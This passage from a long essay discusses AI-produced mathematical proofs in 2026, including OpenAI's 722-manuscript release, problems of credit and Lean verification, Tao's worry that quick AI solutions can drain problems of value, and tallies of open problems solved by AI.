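The Leiden drafters partly avoid this problem by asking everyone to list tools rather than creating a separate class of AI-free papers. But they offer no way to check the lists, and an author who expects readers to discount AI work still has a reason to leave something out. In a case like Stadlmann's, it is safer to reward the method, which anyone can read, and to treat her account of how she found it as credible testimony.

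### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October OpenAI put the attribution rules to a much larger test when it published 722 manuscripts from an internal model on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) compiled the main figures four days later in *On mass-produced math*.

| | Figure on 10 October |
|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI gave the model | About 4,000 |
| Problems with a result in the release | 372 |
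| Share of the 372 that OpenAI claims as fully solved | 63% |
| Share with only special cases solved | 27% |
| Share with a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Proofs withdrawn | 3 |
| Other proofs repaired | 14 |

The model therefore produced some result for about 9% of the open problems and a claimed full solution for about 6%. People seem to have contributed little to each result. OpenAI told reporters that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). On average, a result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at between $100 and $1,000.

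A single prompt can still contain an expert's best idea, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results. For the rest, outsiders cannot tell whether the person who wrote the prompt contributed anything beyond the problem statement.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. Three in 722 is a low rate, and Leech and colleagues consider the repairs normal for work at the frontier, but in October specialists had barely begun to read most of the manuscripts. Other results in the release also depend on each other. For example, the 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions assumes two other new theorems from it.

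None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. That is a point in favour of formal proof, but a Lean file only certifies the statement inside it, and someone has to compare that statement with the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates the risk with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right to most people but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean would accept this version as a statement, but would never accept a proof of it.

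According to the same article, 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary from section 5. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and some of the formal proofs it released were unfinished. As of mid-November, nobody had compared the Lean statements with the papers across the whole collection, although Xena gives no reason to expect that many would fail.

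This kind of checking takes expertise and sometimes expensive hardware. When Anthropic asked the same writer to examine its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to lend the writer one with 96 cores. A mathematician who spends a month on such work gets no theorem out of it and, at best, receives a line of thanks.

DePue, in *Cited by AGI*, counted 16,576 references to 9,399 human authors in OpenAI's manuscripts, or about 23 references per manuscript, so it would be wrong to accuse OpenAI of ignoring the literature altogether. But the counts are a poor measure of credit, because OpenAI often spread one result over several manuscripts with overlapping references. Ben Morris has 58 citations from only two groups of results, while Tao has 103 from 36. A reference list also doesn't show which idea came from whom, whereas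 Axiom's appendix on Stadlmann does.

### Huiberts's criticism and OpenAI's position

OpenAI had faced similar complaints about its ten August results, as Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. The mathematician Sophie Huiberts criticized the October results even more bluntly in *This is normal bad work* (2026). She argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain what they did, separate the new steps from the known ones, and improve on poor earlier explanations. In her view, OpenAI did none of this. She accuses the company of omitting attributions, making serious errors, leaving out promised code, and splitting 372 results into 719 files for no good reason, and she writes that any journal would reject them.

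Huiberts's most original complaint is that OpenAI scooped its own paying customers. Some ChatGPT users had already found some of the results in OpenAI's release and were writing them up properly. An expert who gets a theorem by prompting a model takes on the duty to explain it, but OpenAI took away much of the reward for that work by publishing first. She does not allege theft, but she thinks this looks bad for a company that supplies scientific software.

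Some of her charges are stronger than others. Two manuscripts per problem is not excessive if one of them proves a tool that other papers need, and the rate of known errors is low. Her complaint about explanation is harder to answer, and OpenAI had conceded part of it six days before her essay appeared. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published with the release, OpenAI committed to better citations, exposition and presentation, set out procedures for revising and citing the manuscripts, and promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results.

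The funding could do some good, since it would pay people for work that now earns little credit. It also leaves the explaining to people outside OpenAI, after the company has taken credit for being first. The statement contains nothing about customers whose projects the release overtook.

OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton about how to publish, but did not take all of its advice. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the group asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI replied that it needed such tests to build better tools for scientists. If outsiders had the model, they could at least try the same problems and see how much the results depended on the prompt.

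### Cohn on proofs that nobody has understood

Programmers use the term technical debt for the extra work that hastily written code causes later. Cohn applies it to AI proofs in the title of his September essay. He first argues that a discoverer has to describe a discovery in a usable form, and then many other people have to work through it before it becomes part of what the field knows. Nobody can do this passively, which is why mathematics courses include exercises.

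Cohn writes that current models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. They often produce "math slop", which may be correct and may contain important new ideas but is miserable to read. In New Scientist, as relayed by Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, Tao similarly complains that a model may spend pages on something obvious and then compress the hardest part into a few sentences.

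Mathematicians give less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, even to someone who ends up understanding it better than the discoverer. Cohn expects this custom to change, perhaps quickly. If it does, a company that releases an unreadable proof would get credit for the answer, and the person who turns the proof into something others can learn from would get much of the remaining credit.

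Cohn's example of a proof without understanding is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of three numbers with $a + b = c$. Cohn argues that even if the proof is valid, it has had little effect because other mathematicians cannot follow it. The comparison is unfair to a proof with a sound Lean file, because most number theorists hesitate to use Mochizuki's theorem out of doubt that it is true. They can safely quote a formally verified theorem even if nobody understands the proof.

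Mathematicians have done something like this for decades with the classification of finite simple groups, the list of basic building blocks for finite symmetry. Very few people have read the original proof, which fills thousands of pages, yet hundreds of papers rely on the list. AI results can also lead to further work. OpenAI's August statement cites five human-written papers that followed its solution of the unit-distance problem, including a disproof of the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

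Another objection is that the debt may shrink without any change in customs. If next year's models write clear expositions, mathematicians who spent 2026 rewriting slop by hand will have worked hard for little. Cohn would presumably reply that readers still have to do the exercises, however clear the text. That seems right, but it is a clearer reason to reward learning and teaching than to reward whoever rewrites the proof.

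### Sanderson on motivated explanations

Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, argues in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that if proofs were only ever a stand-in for understanding, mathematicians need to choose another stand-in that they can reward. He suggests the "motivated explanation", meaning any work whose main aim is to answer the question "how would you think of that?" He wants a new and compelling one to earn about as much academic credit as proving an open problem has earned in the past.

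A proof may open with a definition whose purpose becomes clear ten pages later. In a motivated explanation, the author may introduce a new object only after the reader has seen the problem it solves. The author can also start with a slightly wrong idea, show where it fails, and repair it.

OpenAI's proof of 186 would be a good candidate, because nobody could work out the reasoning behind it from the tables of coefficients. An author could begin with the natural requirement that both sums use only numbers with small prime factors, and show how much this weakens the result. The reader might then notice that small primes in one number can make up for a large prime in the other, which leads almost directly to the complementary conditions.

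Sanderson points out that people already do this work but need permission to spend time on it. Timothy Gowers spent about half his working time for some five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a survey of the subject by experts, and said he probably would not have been offered the job without a Fields Medal. A young mathematician who did the same would be taking a serious risk.

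Sanderson admits the main weakness, which is that an explanation can be partly good, whereas a proof is either right or wrong. As he puts it, "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations". He thinks one can test each new idea by asking whether it is clear where the idea came from, and that this is close enough to a yes-or-no question. But two experts may well disagree, since a step that seems natural to someone trained in sieve theory can seem unmotivated to anyone else. Committees would have to rely on taste, which tends to favor famous people.

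Explanations can also mislead readers about credit. Sanderson likes "discovery fiction", Michael Nielsen's term for a made-up route to an idea that starts from a simple mistake. Such a story can show how someone could have found the complementary conditions but leave out Polymath8b, which had proposed the general plan, and Stadlmann, who supplied some of the tools. Authors could correct this by adding a page of real history, but that would often spoil the story.

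There is also no obvious reason for AI systems to stay bad at explanation. If they become good at it, the new stand-in will fail as the old one did. Sanderson's proposal would still help in the meantime, because OpenAI's collection contains several hundred unread manuscripts and few people have a professional reason to explain them.

### Full recognition for a correct proof

Many people find this somewhat grudging. OpenAI's October release included a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis. TechSpot reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had done the same would get "an instant Fields Medal". The theorem shows that the error in the standard estimate for the number of primes up to $x$ is at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. Before October, nobody had proved a bound with any fixed exponent below 1.

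There is a good case for giving AI proofs the same recognition as human ones. Referees are supposed to judge the argument, and the depth of a theorem does not depend on who proved it. Mathematicians take pride in judging work this way. G. H. Hardy discovered Srinivasa Ramanujan, then an unknown clerk in Madras, because he took the formulas in Ramanujan's 1913 letter seriously. A rule that marks down AI proofs would also punish authors who disclose their tools. Under equal recognition, nobody would need to lie about using AI, and readers could trust the disclosures.

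Accepting all of this for the theorem leaves open who should get the reward. A hiring committee treats a proof partly as evidence of what a candidate will do next. If a model found the proof from a one-line prompt, the committee can admire the proof and still know little about the candidate. Full recognition sometimes includes people as well as the model. According to Leech and colleagues, the October paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, so the people who developed those methods should share in the praise.

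Six weeks later, Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis made the October theorem a special case. A mathematician who had proved that theorem by hand would have lost the record, as Stadlmann did, but would still have had the medal, the job offers and the invitations to explain the method.

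## Tao's argument that a quick AI solution can cost mathematics more than it gives

On 3 September, the day he wrote about Stadlmann's result, Tao posted a six-part thread on the Navier–Stokes problem, which was then open. He thought it increasingly realistic that AI would produce a solution that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". He used "contaminates" to describe damage to what a problem can still produce, mainly when people leave it, but also when people stay and never look for a better approach.

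The example suits his argument because the answer has little direct use. Engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids and know from experience where the simulations fail. A proof that smooth flows stay smooth, or an artificial example of one that doesn't, would hardly change their work. Most of the problem's value must therefore come from what mathematicians learn by attempting it.

Tao's argument combines four claims. Mathematicians pose hard problems mainly because trying to solve them develops the field. A solution produced for a benchmark adds little that others can use. People then stop working on the problem. They cannot easily replace it, because good problems are scarce and slow to find. If all four claims are true, a correct proof can leave a field worse off than if the problem had stayed open.

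The claim about why mathematicians pose problems is the easiest to accept, at least for prime gaps, where it makes no practical difference whether the bound is 246 or 186. It is weaker for questions with practical consequences, such as whether an encryption scheme is secure. The other three claims need more evidence.

### Solved problems as a measure of progress

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, test scores may reflect what pupils know until a school starts teaching only what is on the test. 梦晨 reports that Tao applied this to solved problems. A person could hardly solve a hard problem without learning something useful, so solutions were a reasonable sign that understanding had grown.

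On 10 September Tao suggested why mathematicians had settled on this measure. Many of them enjoy the subject for its playful, childlike side, which often leads, very indirectly, to advances in science and engineering. But they talk to funders about solving designated problems because that sounds more serious. He called this a "polite fiction" that worked because human solvers needed both play and discipline. AI systems can pursue the stated goal directly, without "any incentive to take the slow, whimsical path".

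Goodhart's law explains why the number of solved problems might stop tracking understanding, but it doesn't show that understanding will fall. In his October slides, Tao made the stronger claim that blindly optimizing for solved problems is now "actively harmful". That is true only if AI solutions displace something, which depends largely on whether people leave and whether they have anywhere good to go.

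### How good problems could run out

Open problems that would teach mathematicians something are scarce, even though mathematicians can invent as many problems as they like. Tao compares this to a country that is short of drinking water while surrounded by an ocean. Anyone can ask for the $10^{10^{10}}$th digit of π, but there is no reason to think that finding it would teach anybody anything. Most possible problems are like this, or are too easy or too hard for mathematicians to learn much by working on them with current methods.

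Tao describes the search for better problems in terms of a "difficulty landscape", a map of problems on which height stands for difficulty. Mathematicians look for problems slightly too hard for their methods, because attempting them shows what the methods lack. Tao argues that AI has flattened this landscape in many areas. If one prompt solves both the easy problems and the instructive ones, a researcher can no longer tell them apart by trying them.

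The prime gap problem shows why such a map is useful. The step from 246 to 240 was instructive because it was the smallest possible one, and it still required Stadlmann to combine two kinds of distribution estimate. Someone who sees only the bound of 186 doesn't learn this. But the proof of 182 still gives some indication of where progress becomes hard, since it succeeds by such a small margin that the next step probably needs a new idea.

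Tao adds that nobody knows which problems AI can solve and which it can't. The technology changes quickly, and he accuses the companies of refusing to disclose their failures or how they reach their solutions. One exception, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, is a Google DeepMind team that reported in May that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars each. The team had chosen problems that people had already written in formal logic, so outsiders could roughly work out which ones the agent had failed to solve, though such a list goes out of date with the next model.

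Tao called the mining of good problems "non-renewable", which is a little too strong because work on old problems leads to new ones. As an invented example, suppose a field has 100 good problems, and every two solutions lead, on average, to one new problem. Mathematicians will then solve about 200 problems before they run out. If each solution leads to at least one new problem, the supply can last forever. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI solutions lead to fewer new problems than human ones.

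Clearing away minor problems also has some value. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who started the website erdosproblems.com in 2023, hoped that modern methods would deal with the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". AI could do that quickly, but it can also solve the interesting, difficult problems, as OpenAI's solution of the unit-distance problem showed.

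### The race of 2013 and Polymath

Tao illustrates his argument by telling the history of prime gaps after 2005 twice, first as it happened. The competition began with Zhang's proof in 2013. Zhang had by then been teaching at the University of New Hampshire for more than a decade. 梦晨 mistakenly places his sandwich shop job, which he held in the 1990s, at the time of the proof.

Zhang had made little effort to find the smallest bound his proof could give, so others could quickly improve on 70,000,000. Tim Trudgian got below 60 million in a short note that he called "a poor man's improvement". People posted new records in blog comments, sometimes several in a day, and by early June the bound was about 5 million. This rush reminded Tao of AI benchmarks.

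Tao proposed the Polymath project on 4 June. Its participants divided the proof into parts, such as finding narrower tuples and improving the distribution estimates, and worked on them publicly on blogs and a wiki. After two months of intensive work, they had lowered the bound to 4,680. They published under the shared name D. H. J. Polymath, so there was little personal credit to compete for.

The Polymath contributors still pursued the numerical target. Their wiki had a table of the latest bounds, and lowering the number was much of the fun. Unlike in the rush, people had to explain each improvement before the others could use it.

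Maynard found his sieve method outside the project and announced it that November. He then joined the second round, which lowered the bound to 246 by April 2014. Within a year of the announcement, he had also used the sieve to prove a new result about unusually large prime gaps, and it is now a standard tool in analytic number theory.

### The imagined history

In Tao's second version, as 梦晨 summarizes it, today's benchmark-driven AI companies already exist in 2005. Several of these companies join a race less than a month after Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım present their method. The companies spend millions of dollars on computing, bring the bound down to the low three digits, get stuck and move on to the next benchmark.

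Mathematicians now regard the problem as saturated, and most turn to other questions. Hardly anyone is willing or able to digest the results. Nobody writes a professional preprint or publishes a paper, and the arguments never reach classrooms or textbooks.

In Tao's hypothetical timeline, around 2010 one of the few mathematicians still in the area works through hundreds of pages of AI output and extracts the equivalent of Maynard's sieve. They keep it secret because publishing any new insight would set off another race. By 2012 they have failed to prove the twin prime conjecture, even with the latest AI help, and give up without publishing their partial results. In 2013 Zhang is still working in the sandwich shop and Maynard has gone into other research. For 2026 Tao wrote only "???".

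Some of these steps resemble things that happened in 2026, while others are conjecture.

| Step in the imagined history | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies race for a lower bound | Strong: two companies announced bounds within hours of each other |
| They spend millions of dollars | OpenAI did so on Navier–Stokes; the cost of its prime gap proof is unclear |
| Nobody writes proper papers | Mostly contradicted: Axiom Math and OpenAI both released papers, though in a hurry |
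| Mathematicians leave the problem | Some have left the Erdős problems; nobody has counted for prime gaps |
| Someone finds the key idea but hides it | Conjecture |
| Zhang and Maynard never do their work | Conjecture |

Nearly all of the loss in the story depends on the mathematician's decision to hide the idea. They have Maynard's idea by about 2010, three years before Maynard did. If they had published it, number theorists would have had the sieve earlier than in the real history, and a much better bound as well. The rumours of 2026, by contrast, mostly led people to publish sooner.

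The imagined companies' systems would also have to be more inventive than a benchmark race requires. The 2005 method gives no fixed bound without the unproved conjecture, so within weeks they would have to discover something like Maynard's sieve or Zhang's estimates, neither of which was in the literature then. In 2026, OpenAI's model could draw on both, as well as on Stadlmann's work.

This last point also supports Tao's argument. If the companies had discouraged people from working on prime gaps in 2005, mathematicians might never have developed the distribution estimates that Stadlmann and OpenAI both used. A company that wins a race this year may be using up ideas that people found slowly and wrote down carefully ten years ago.

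No one can know whether Zhang would have stopped. He had worked alone for years with little encouragement, so he may have cared less than most people about what was fashionable. Prime gaps also favour Tao's argument as an example, because research on them went unusually well in the decade after 2005. Many open problems produce very little for decades, and mathematics would lose much less if AI quickly solved one of those.

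### What the proof of Erdős problem #1196 added

Erdős problem #1196 is good evidence against the claim that AI solutions add little. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as in {4, 6, 9}. The problem is to show that if every member of a primitive set $A$ is at least $x$, then

$$\sum_{a \in A} \frac{1}{a \log a} \le 1 + o(1),$$

where $o(1)$ stands for an amount that shrinks to zero as $x$ grows. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford had thought about this for seven years and discussed it with Maynard and other specialists, so the AI had not simply picked a problem that nobody had tried.

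GPT-5.4 Pro found a surprisingly short proof. The connection with probability starts from a familiar fact about divisors. Let $\Lambda(q)$ be $\log p$ if $q$ is a power of a prime $p$, and 0 otherwise. The values of $\Lambda(q)$ over all the divisors $q$ of $n$ sum to $\log n$, so the fractions $\Lambda(q)/\log n$ add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities.

A random walk moves from $n$ to $n/q$ with probability $\Lambda(q)/\log n$. From 12 it goes to 6 or to 3 with a chance of about 28% each, and to 4 with a chance of about 44%. If the walks start from suitably chosen very large numbers, the chance of visiting a given large number $a$ is about $1/(a \log a)$. Each number a walk visits divides the one before, so a walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of visiting the members of $A$ therefore add up to at most about 1, the bound Erdős wanted.

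A random process like this, in which the next step depends only on the current position, is called a Markov process. Tao wrote that the AI's paper had inadvertently shown a closer link between Markov processes and how whole numbers factor than anyone had made explicit before. He thought this contribution went well beyond the problem.

The word "inadvertently" matters because people had to notice the link. Tao and Lichtman co-wrote a paper on the problem in May with Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two friends in their early twenties who had been trying AI models on Erdős problems. The proof was also short enough for experts to study closely. The case shows that an AI solution can be fruitful, but the conditions were better than in the race Tao imagines.

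The unit-distance problem is a harder case for Tao's argument, since OpenAI solved it with an internal model and announced it with great publicity. But OpenAI also released a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians discussed the proof and gave a streamlined version. That must have made it easier for others to use the new techniques within days.

In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, goes further than these examples and writes that the AI systems he has worked with "are already producing beautiful new ideas". If so, it is no longer generally true that AI solutions add little. But he also expects that all mathematicians will soon experience being unable to keep up, and a field gains little from ideas that nobody has time to absorb.

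### Whether people leave a solved problem

An obvious objection to Tao is that mathematicians who have an answer can still want to know why it is true. If an oracle could reliably tell them which conjectures are true, they would still look for proofs. Most number theorists believed the Riemann hypothesis long before Alpöge proved it, and many had proved theorems that assumed it, without losing interest in the hypothesis.

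In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) makes a related point about the Langlands program, a large network of conjectures that connects number theory with other parts of mathematics. He writes that even if OpenAI had solved every problem in the program, it would be naive to think this had "solved number theory". He compares that claim to saying that the periodic table solved chemistry.

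The objection is right about curiosity, but an oracle would do less damage than an unreadable proof. If an oracle only reveals that a statement is true, the first person to find a proof can still publish a new theorem. Once a company has published a verified proof that nobody understands, no one else can be the first to prove the theorem, and explaining the proof does less to help someone get a job. People may therefore work on something else even if they want to understand the result as much as before.

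A human mathematician's success has led others to leave a field before. In the 1970s William Thurston quickly solved many of the main problems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He later recalled that within a few years people were advising students to avoid the subject because he was clearing it out, although many interesting questions remained. He partly blamed his own papers, which were hard for outsiders to get into. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching others the background, and that field grew.

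Thurston told this story in a 1994 essay that De Toffoli and Duede cite on the value of understanding. The story is probably the best evidence for Tao's claim that people leave. It also shows that the damage can be avoided, since Thurston got a better outcome by changing how he shared his work. He still drew criticism, and De Toffoli and Duede mention a complaint that his incomplete proofs about three-dimensional spaces had become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration".

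The Erdős problems offer more recent evidence, because AI has solved so many of them so quickly. After Bloom added a comment section to his website in August 2025, professionals and amateurs worked together there in lively discussions. That November, Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, posted progress on problem #1102. Tao commented that he thought he had found a flaw, but van Doorn persuaded him that the argument was correct.

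By the following summer, some of the experts had left the community. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he no longer tries to solve them. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he said. Tao had also stepped away, though the reason given was to get other work done.

Van Doorn stayed, although he says that current AI systems are much better at mathematics than he is. He says he turns their arguments into proofs that are simpler, more general and easier to read. He compares the work to playing the piano, which people do because they enjoy it, whether or not a machine could do it better. He used to struggle alone in his room, but now strangers write to ask whether he wants to think about an idea with them.

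So AI has made these problems more accessible to people with less training and less interesting to at least one leading expert. Counting participants could therefore miss the loss that worries Tao, because a community can grow while losing the people best able to turn a solution into a method. Another problem, according to Bloom, is that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI has written and checked, and that no human has read or ever will read.

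These are only a few people's reactions, and Erdős problems are not typical of research. Many are small puzzles that someone can work on for a week, so people lose little by dropping them. Alon still expects most good mathematicians to use AI, and he has plenty of other problems to work on.

### Better solutions and harder problems

Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Chess players carried on because they value playing as well as winning. De Toffoli and Duede see some truth in the comparison but think mathematicians would concede too much by accepting it. They argue that mathematicians also develop concepts, unify different areas and educate students, so mathematics isn't a game that AI has won.

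Their distinction between an answer and a solution implies that OpenAI hasn't really solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Clay Institute asks for a proof because a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". On this view, AI has not used up the problem, because mathematicians still don't have the solution they wanted.

That partly answers Tao's worry about supply. Every unreadable proof leaves behind the good problem of finding a readable one, and people now know which answer to aim for. But De Toffoli and Duede's distinction can't keep people working on a problem if hiring committees think the first proof finished it.

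Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University, who works on formal proof, is more hopeful. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) agrees that AI has disrupted the usual routine of simplifying a hard problem until it can be solved and then varying the details. He also agrees that solving problems no longer automatically brings understanding if AI does the work. But he thinks mathematicians can respond by trying harder problems and thinking "bigger thoughts".

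Tao argues for working on harder problems because AI models, which can draw on the whole literature and run without rest, do best when they can combine existing techniques. He doubts that every interesting question can be answered this way. He said this on 5 October, the day before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts and about six weeks before Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Harder problems remain, but mathematicians can be less sure than he was that these will stay beyond AI's abilities for long.

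His second suggestion has held up better. In 1853 Bernhard Riemann offered three topics for a lecture he had to give to teach at Göttingen, and Carl Friedrich Gauss reportedly chose the one Riemann had prepared least. The lecture introduced a general notion of curved space that Albert Einstein later needed for general relativity. Avigad, who credits the example to Matthew Ballard, points out that no training system could have scored Riemann's choices, because the benefits were too diffuse and took decades to appear.

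Avigad is reassured that mathematicians choose their own problems and decide which solutions they like. Tao would presumably agree that they can choose, but he worries about how they will choose well. People usually develop a sense of which questions are promising by working on earlier ones. Riemann could rely on decades of work on curved surfaces, including Gauss's, and few people could have asked his questions without it.

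### Racing for benchmarks and Erdős problem #1026

Tao uses AI himself and doesn't think it has to harm mathematics. 梦晨 reports that in March 2026 Tao called it ready for serious use in mathematics and theoretical physics, because it now saved more time than it wasted. He objects to particular ways of using it, such as working without experts in the field, making no effort to help people understand the result, skipping peer review and using AI only to reach a number. He thinks these practices did little harm in 2025, when AI tools could not yet solve whole problems alone.

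By that standard, Tao's criticism fits OpenAI's prime gap proof much better than Axiom Math's, even though OpenAI's has the more original idea.

Tao's example of AI used well is the work on Erdős problem #1026 in late 2025. The problem is to find the largest share of the total that one can always collect from a list of $n$ positive numbers by choosing a subsequence that only rises or only falls. If four nearly equal numbers are in the order second smallest, smallest, largest, second largest, such a subsequence has at most two members, so one can collect only about half the total.

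Erdős had stated the problem vaguely, and people on Bloom's website first had to agree on what he meant. The AI system Aristotle then proved in Lean that the guaranteed share is $1/k$ when $n = k^2$. Tao used another AI tool to explore other values of $n$, and the results suggested a general formula. Someone noticed a connection with a different Erdős problem, about packing squares into a larger square, and a recent paper on that problem contained what was missing. The participants got both an answer and a link between two questions that had seemed unrelated.

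No company had much to gain from being first on #1026, which probably made cooperation easier. For when the stakes are higher, Tao (2026) proposed on 5 September that companies compete instead to "be the first to announce a new mathematical insight". That would be harder to judge than a race for the smallest prime gap bound. If companies agreed on a way to score insights, Goodhart's law would apply to that score as well.

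## Which problems human mathematicians can still claim

A mathematician who calls an open problem "mine" might mean that they can solve it before AI does, that others should leave it to them, or that people will still value their work on it after AI has solved it. Stadlmann was first to prove a bound of 240, but others did not hold back so that she could improve it. Van Doorn rewrites AI proofs of Erdős problems so that people can follow them. He isn't trying to be first, and he still finds people who want to work with him.

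### How many open problems AI has solved

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the broadest count, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026), which identifies djbinder as the AI risk researcher Damon Binder, relays a breakdown for the top 300. AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 88 of these in 2026, and people alone resolved seven.

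People may have done about as well as in other years, even though they account for only seven of the 95 solutions. From 1992 to 2025, mathematicians solved on average less than one of the top 100 problems a year. If they solved the rest of the list at a similar rate, a normal year would have seen about three solutions in the top 300. Less famous problems are probably solved more often, so seven is not obviously low. It may be slightly too high, because it depends on authors disclosing any help from AI.

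The count also doesn't show that AI can solve a third of all open problems. Papers mention a problem often if it is old and has many consequences, and AI companies like such problems for the publicity. One proof can also settle several entries, as Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis also settled the Riemann hypothesis.

The evidence suggests that mathematicians are unlikely to keep the proofs for themselves and leave only the counterexamples to machines, even though a computer can search for a counterexample by brute force. In djbinder's top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results in 2026 and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in OpenAI's October release, 78 of 372.

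To judge the risk to a particular problem, a mathematician would also need to know how often AI fails. When OpenAI announced ten results on 1 August, each costing less than $2,000, Willison (2026) pointed out that there was no information on how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that month that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried.

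Four results from 2026 include the number of problems tried:

| When | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 353 Erdős problems already written in formal logic | 9 | 3% |
| June | 10 in the First Proof test | 7, across four AI systems | 70% |
| By August | 50 in the FrontierMath set of open problems | 3 | 6% |
| October | About 4,000 that OpenAI gave its model | 372, some only in part | 9% |

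The choice of problems probably explains most of the variation. First Proof is a test for AI systems, and 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers, Johnson reported in the Washington Post article *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*. The research group Epoch AI picked the FrontierMath problems with advice from mathematicians. *About FrontierMath* explains that the group wanted a "denominator" for impressive AI results, which a fixed set of problems provides. According to the comment on Understanding AI, the three problems solved by August were on the less interesting side.

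OpenAI's 9% is also hard to interpret. Leech and colleagues note that the company had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. The later model was presumably no worse, so the 4,000 problems were probably harder or less carefully chosen. Most of the October results took little computing, and a group of 10,000 agents like the one that solved Navier–Stokes might still solve a problem that an attempt on that smaller scale did not.

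Another approach is to use problem lists that nobody could have drawn up with AI in mind, such as David Hilbert's from 1900. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls this a crude measure. Such lists are short, and their problems differ greatly in difficulty.

### The race for high-rank elliptic curves

In one contest from the autumn, AI got stuck. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, except for certain values of $a$ and $b$. Number theorists look for its rational points, the solutions in which $x$ and $y$ are both fractions. The curve $y^2 = x^3 - 2$ has the rational point $(3, 5)$, because $25 = 27 - 2$. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at another rational point, $(1.29, 0.383)$, and repeating such steps gives infinitely many. This curve has rank 1 because one starting point is enough. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting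 points, and so on.

Most elliptic curves have rank 0 or 1, and high ranks are extremely rare. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, covered the search for high-rank curves on 19 November. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ava Howell, a systems engineer, announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. People using AI have since found thousands more with those ranks. After a search of roughly $10^{19}$ curves, three are known to have rank at least 32.

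All of the new curves come from Elkies's 2006 technique of slicing a suitable surface to get a family of promising curves. Andrej Dujella of the University of Zagreb calls AI "a real participant in the search" but points out that a person built the geometric object behind the records. For decades, mathematicians knew of only one useful surface. Since August, Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who works on microchips at Samsung, has found several others.

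Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily high. Blair Butler of the University of Sydney, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, thinks settling the question would take a "genuine new idea". Lewis Combes, who worked on the same curve, had half expected someone with an unpublished general method to advertise it by announcing new records every week after August. The records didn't come, and he sees no sign that any person or computer has such a method.

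This is good evidence that a larger search doesn't automatically produce a theory. It is weaker evidence that AI can't find one, because Quanta Magazine describes no large AI effort to settle whether ranks have a limit. People have used their machines to search for higher ranks because those earn a place on the leaderboard.

### How long the limits have lasted

That column's headline described the race as showing "AI's current limits". The next day Alpöge, who had helped find the rank-30 curve, announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The question about ranks is still open, but the column would have misled anyone who used it to judge which famous problems were safe.

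Experts have done little better. About a month before Alpöge's announcement, Tao estimated that people and AI together would prove the Riemann hypothesis around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). The August comment on Understanding AI cited a remark by OpenAI researcher Noam Brown and gave the Millennium Prize problems as examples of problems OpenAI had failed to solve, but the company solved one of them in early September.

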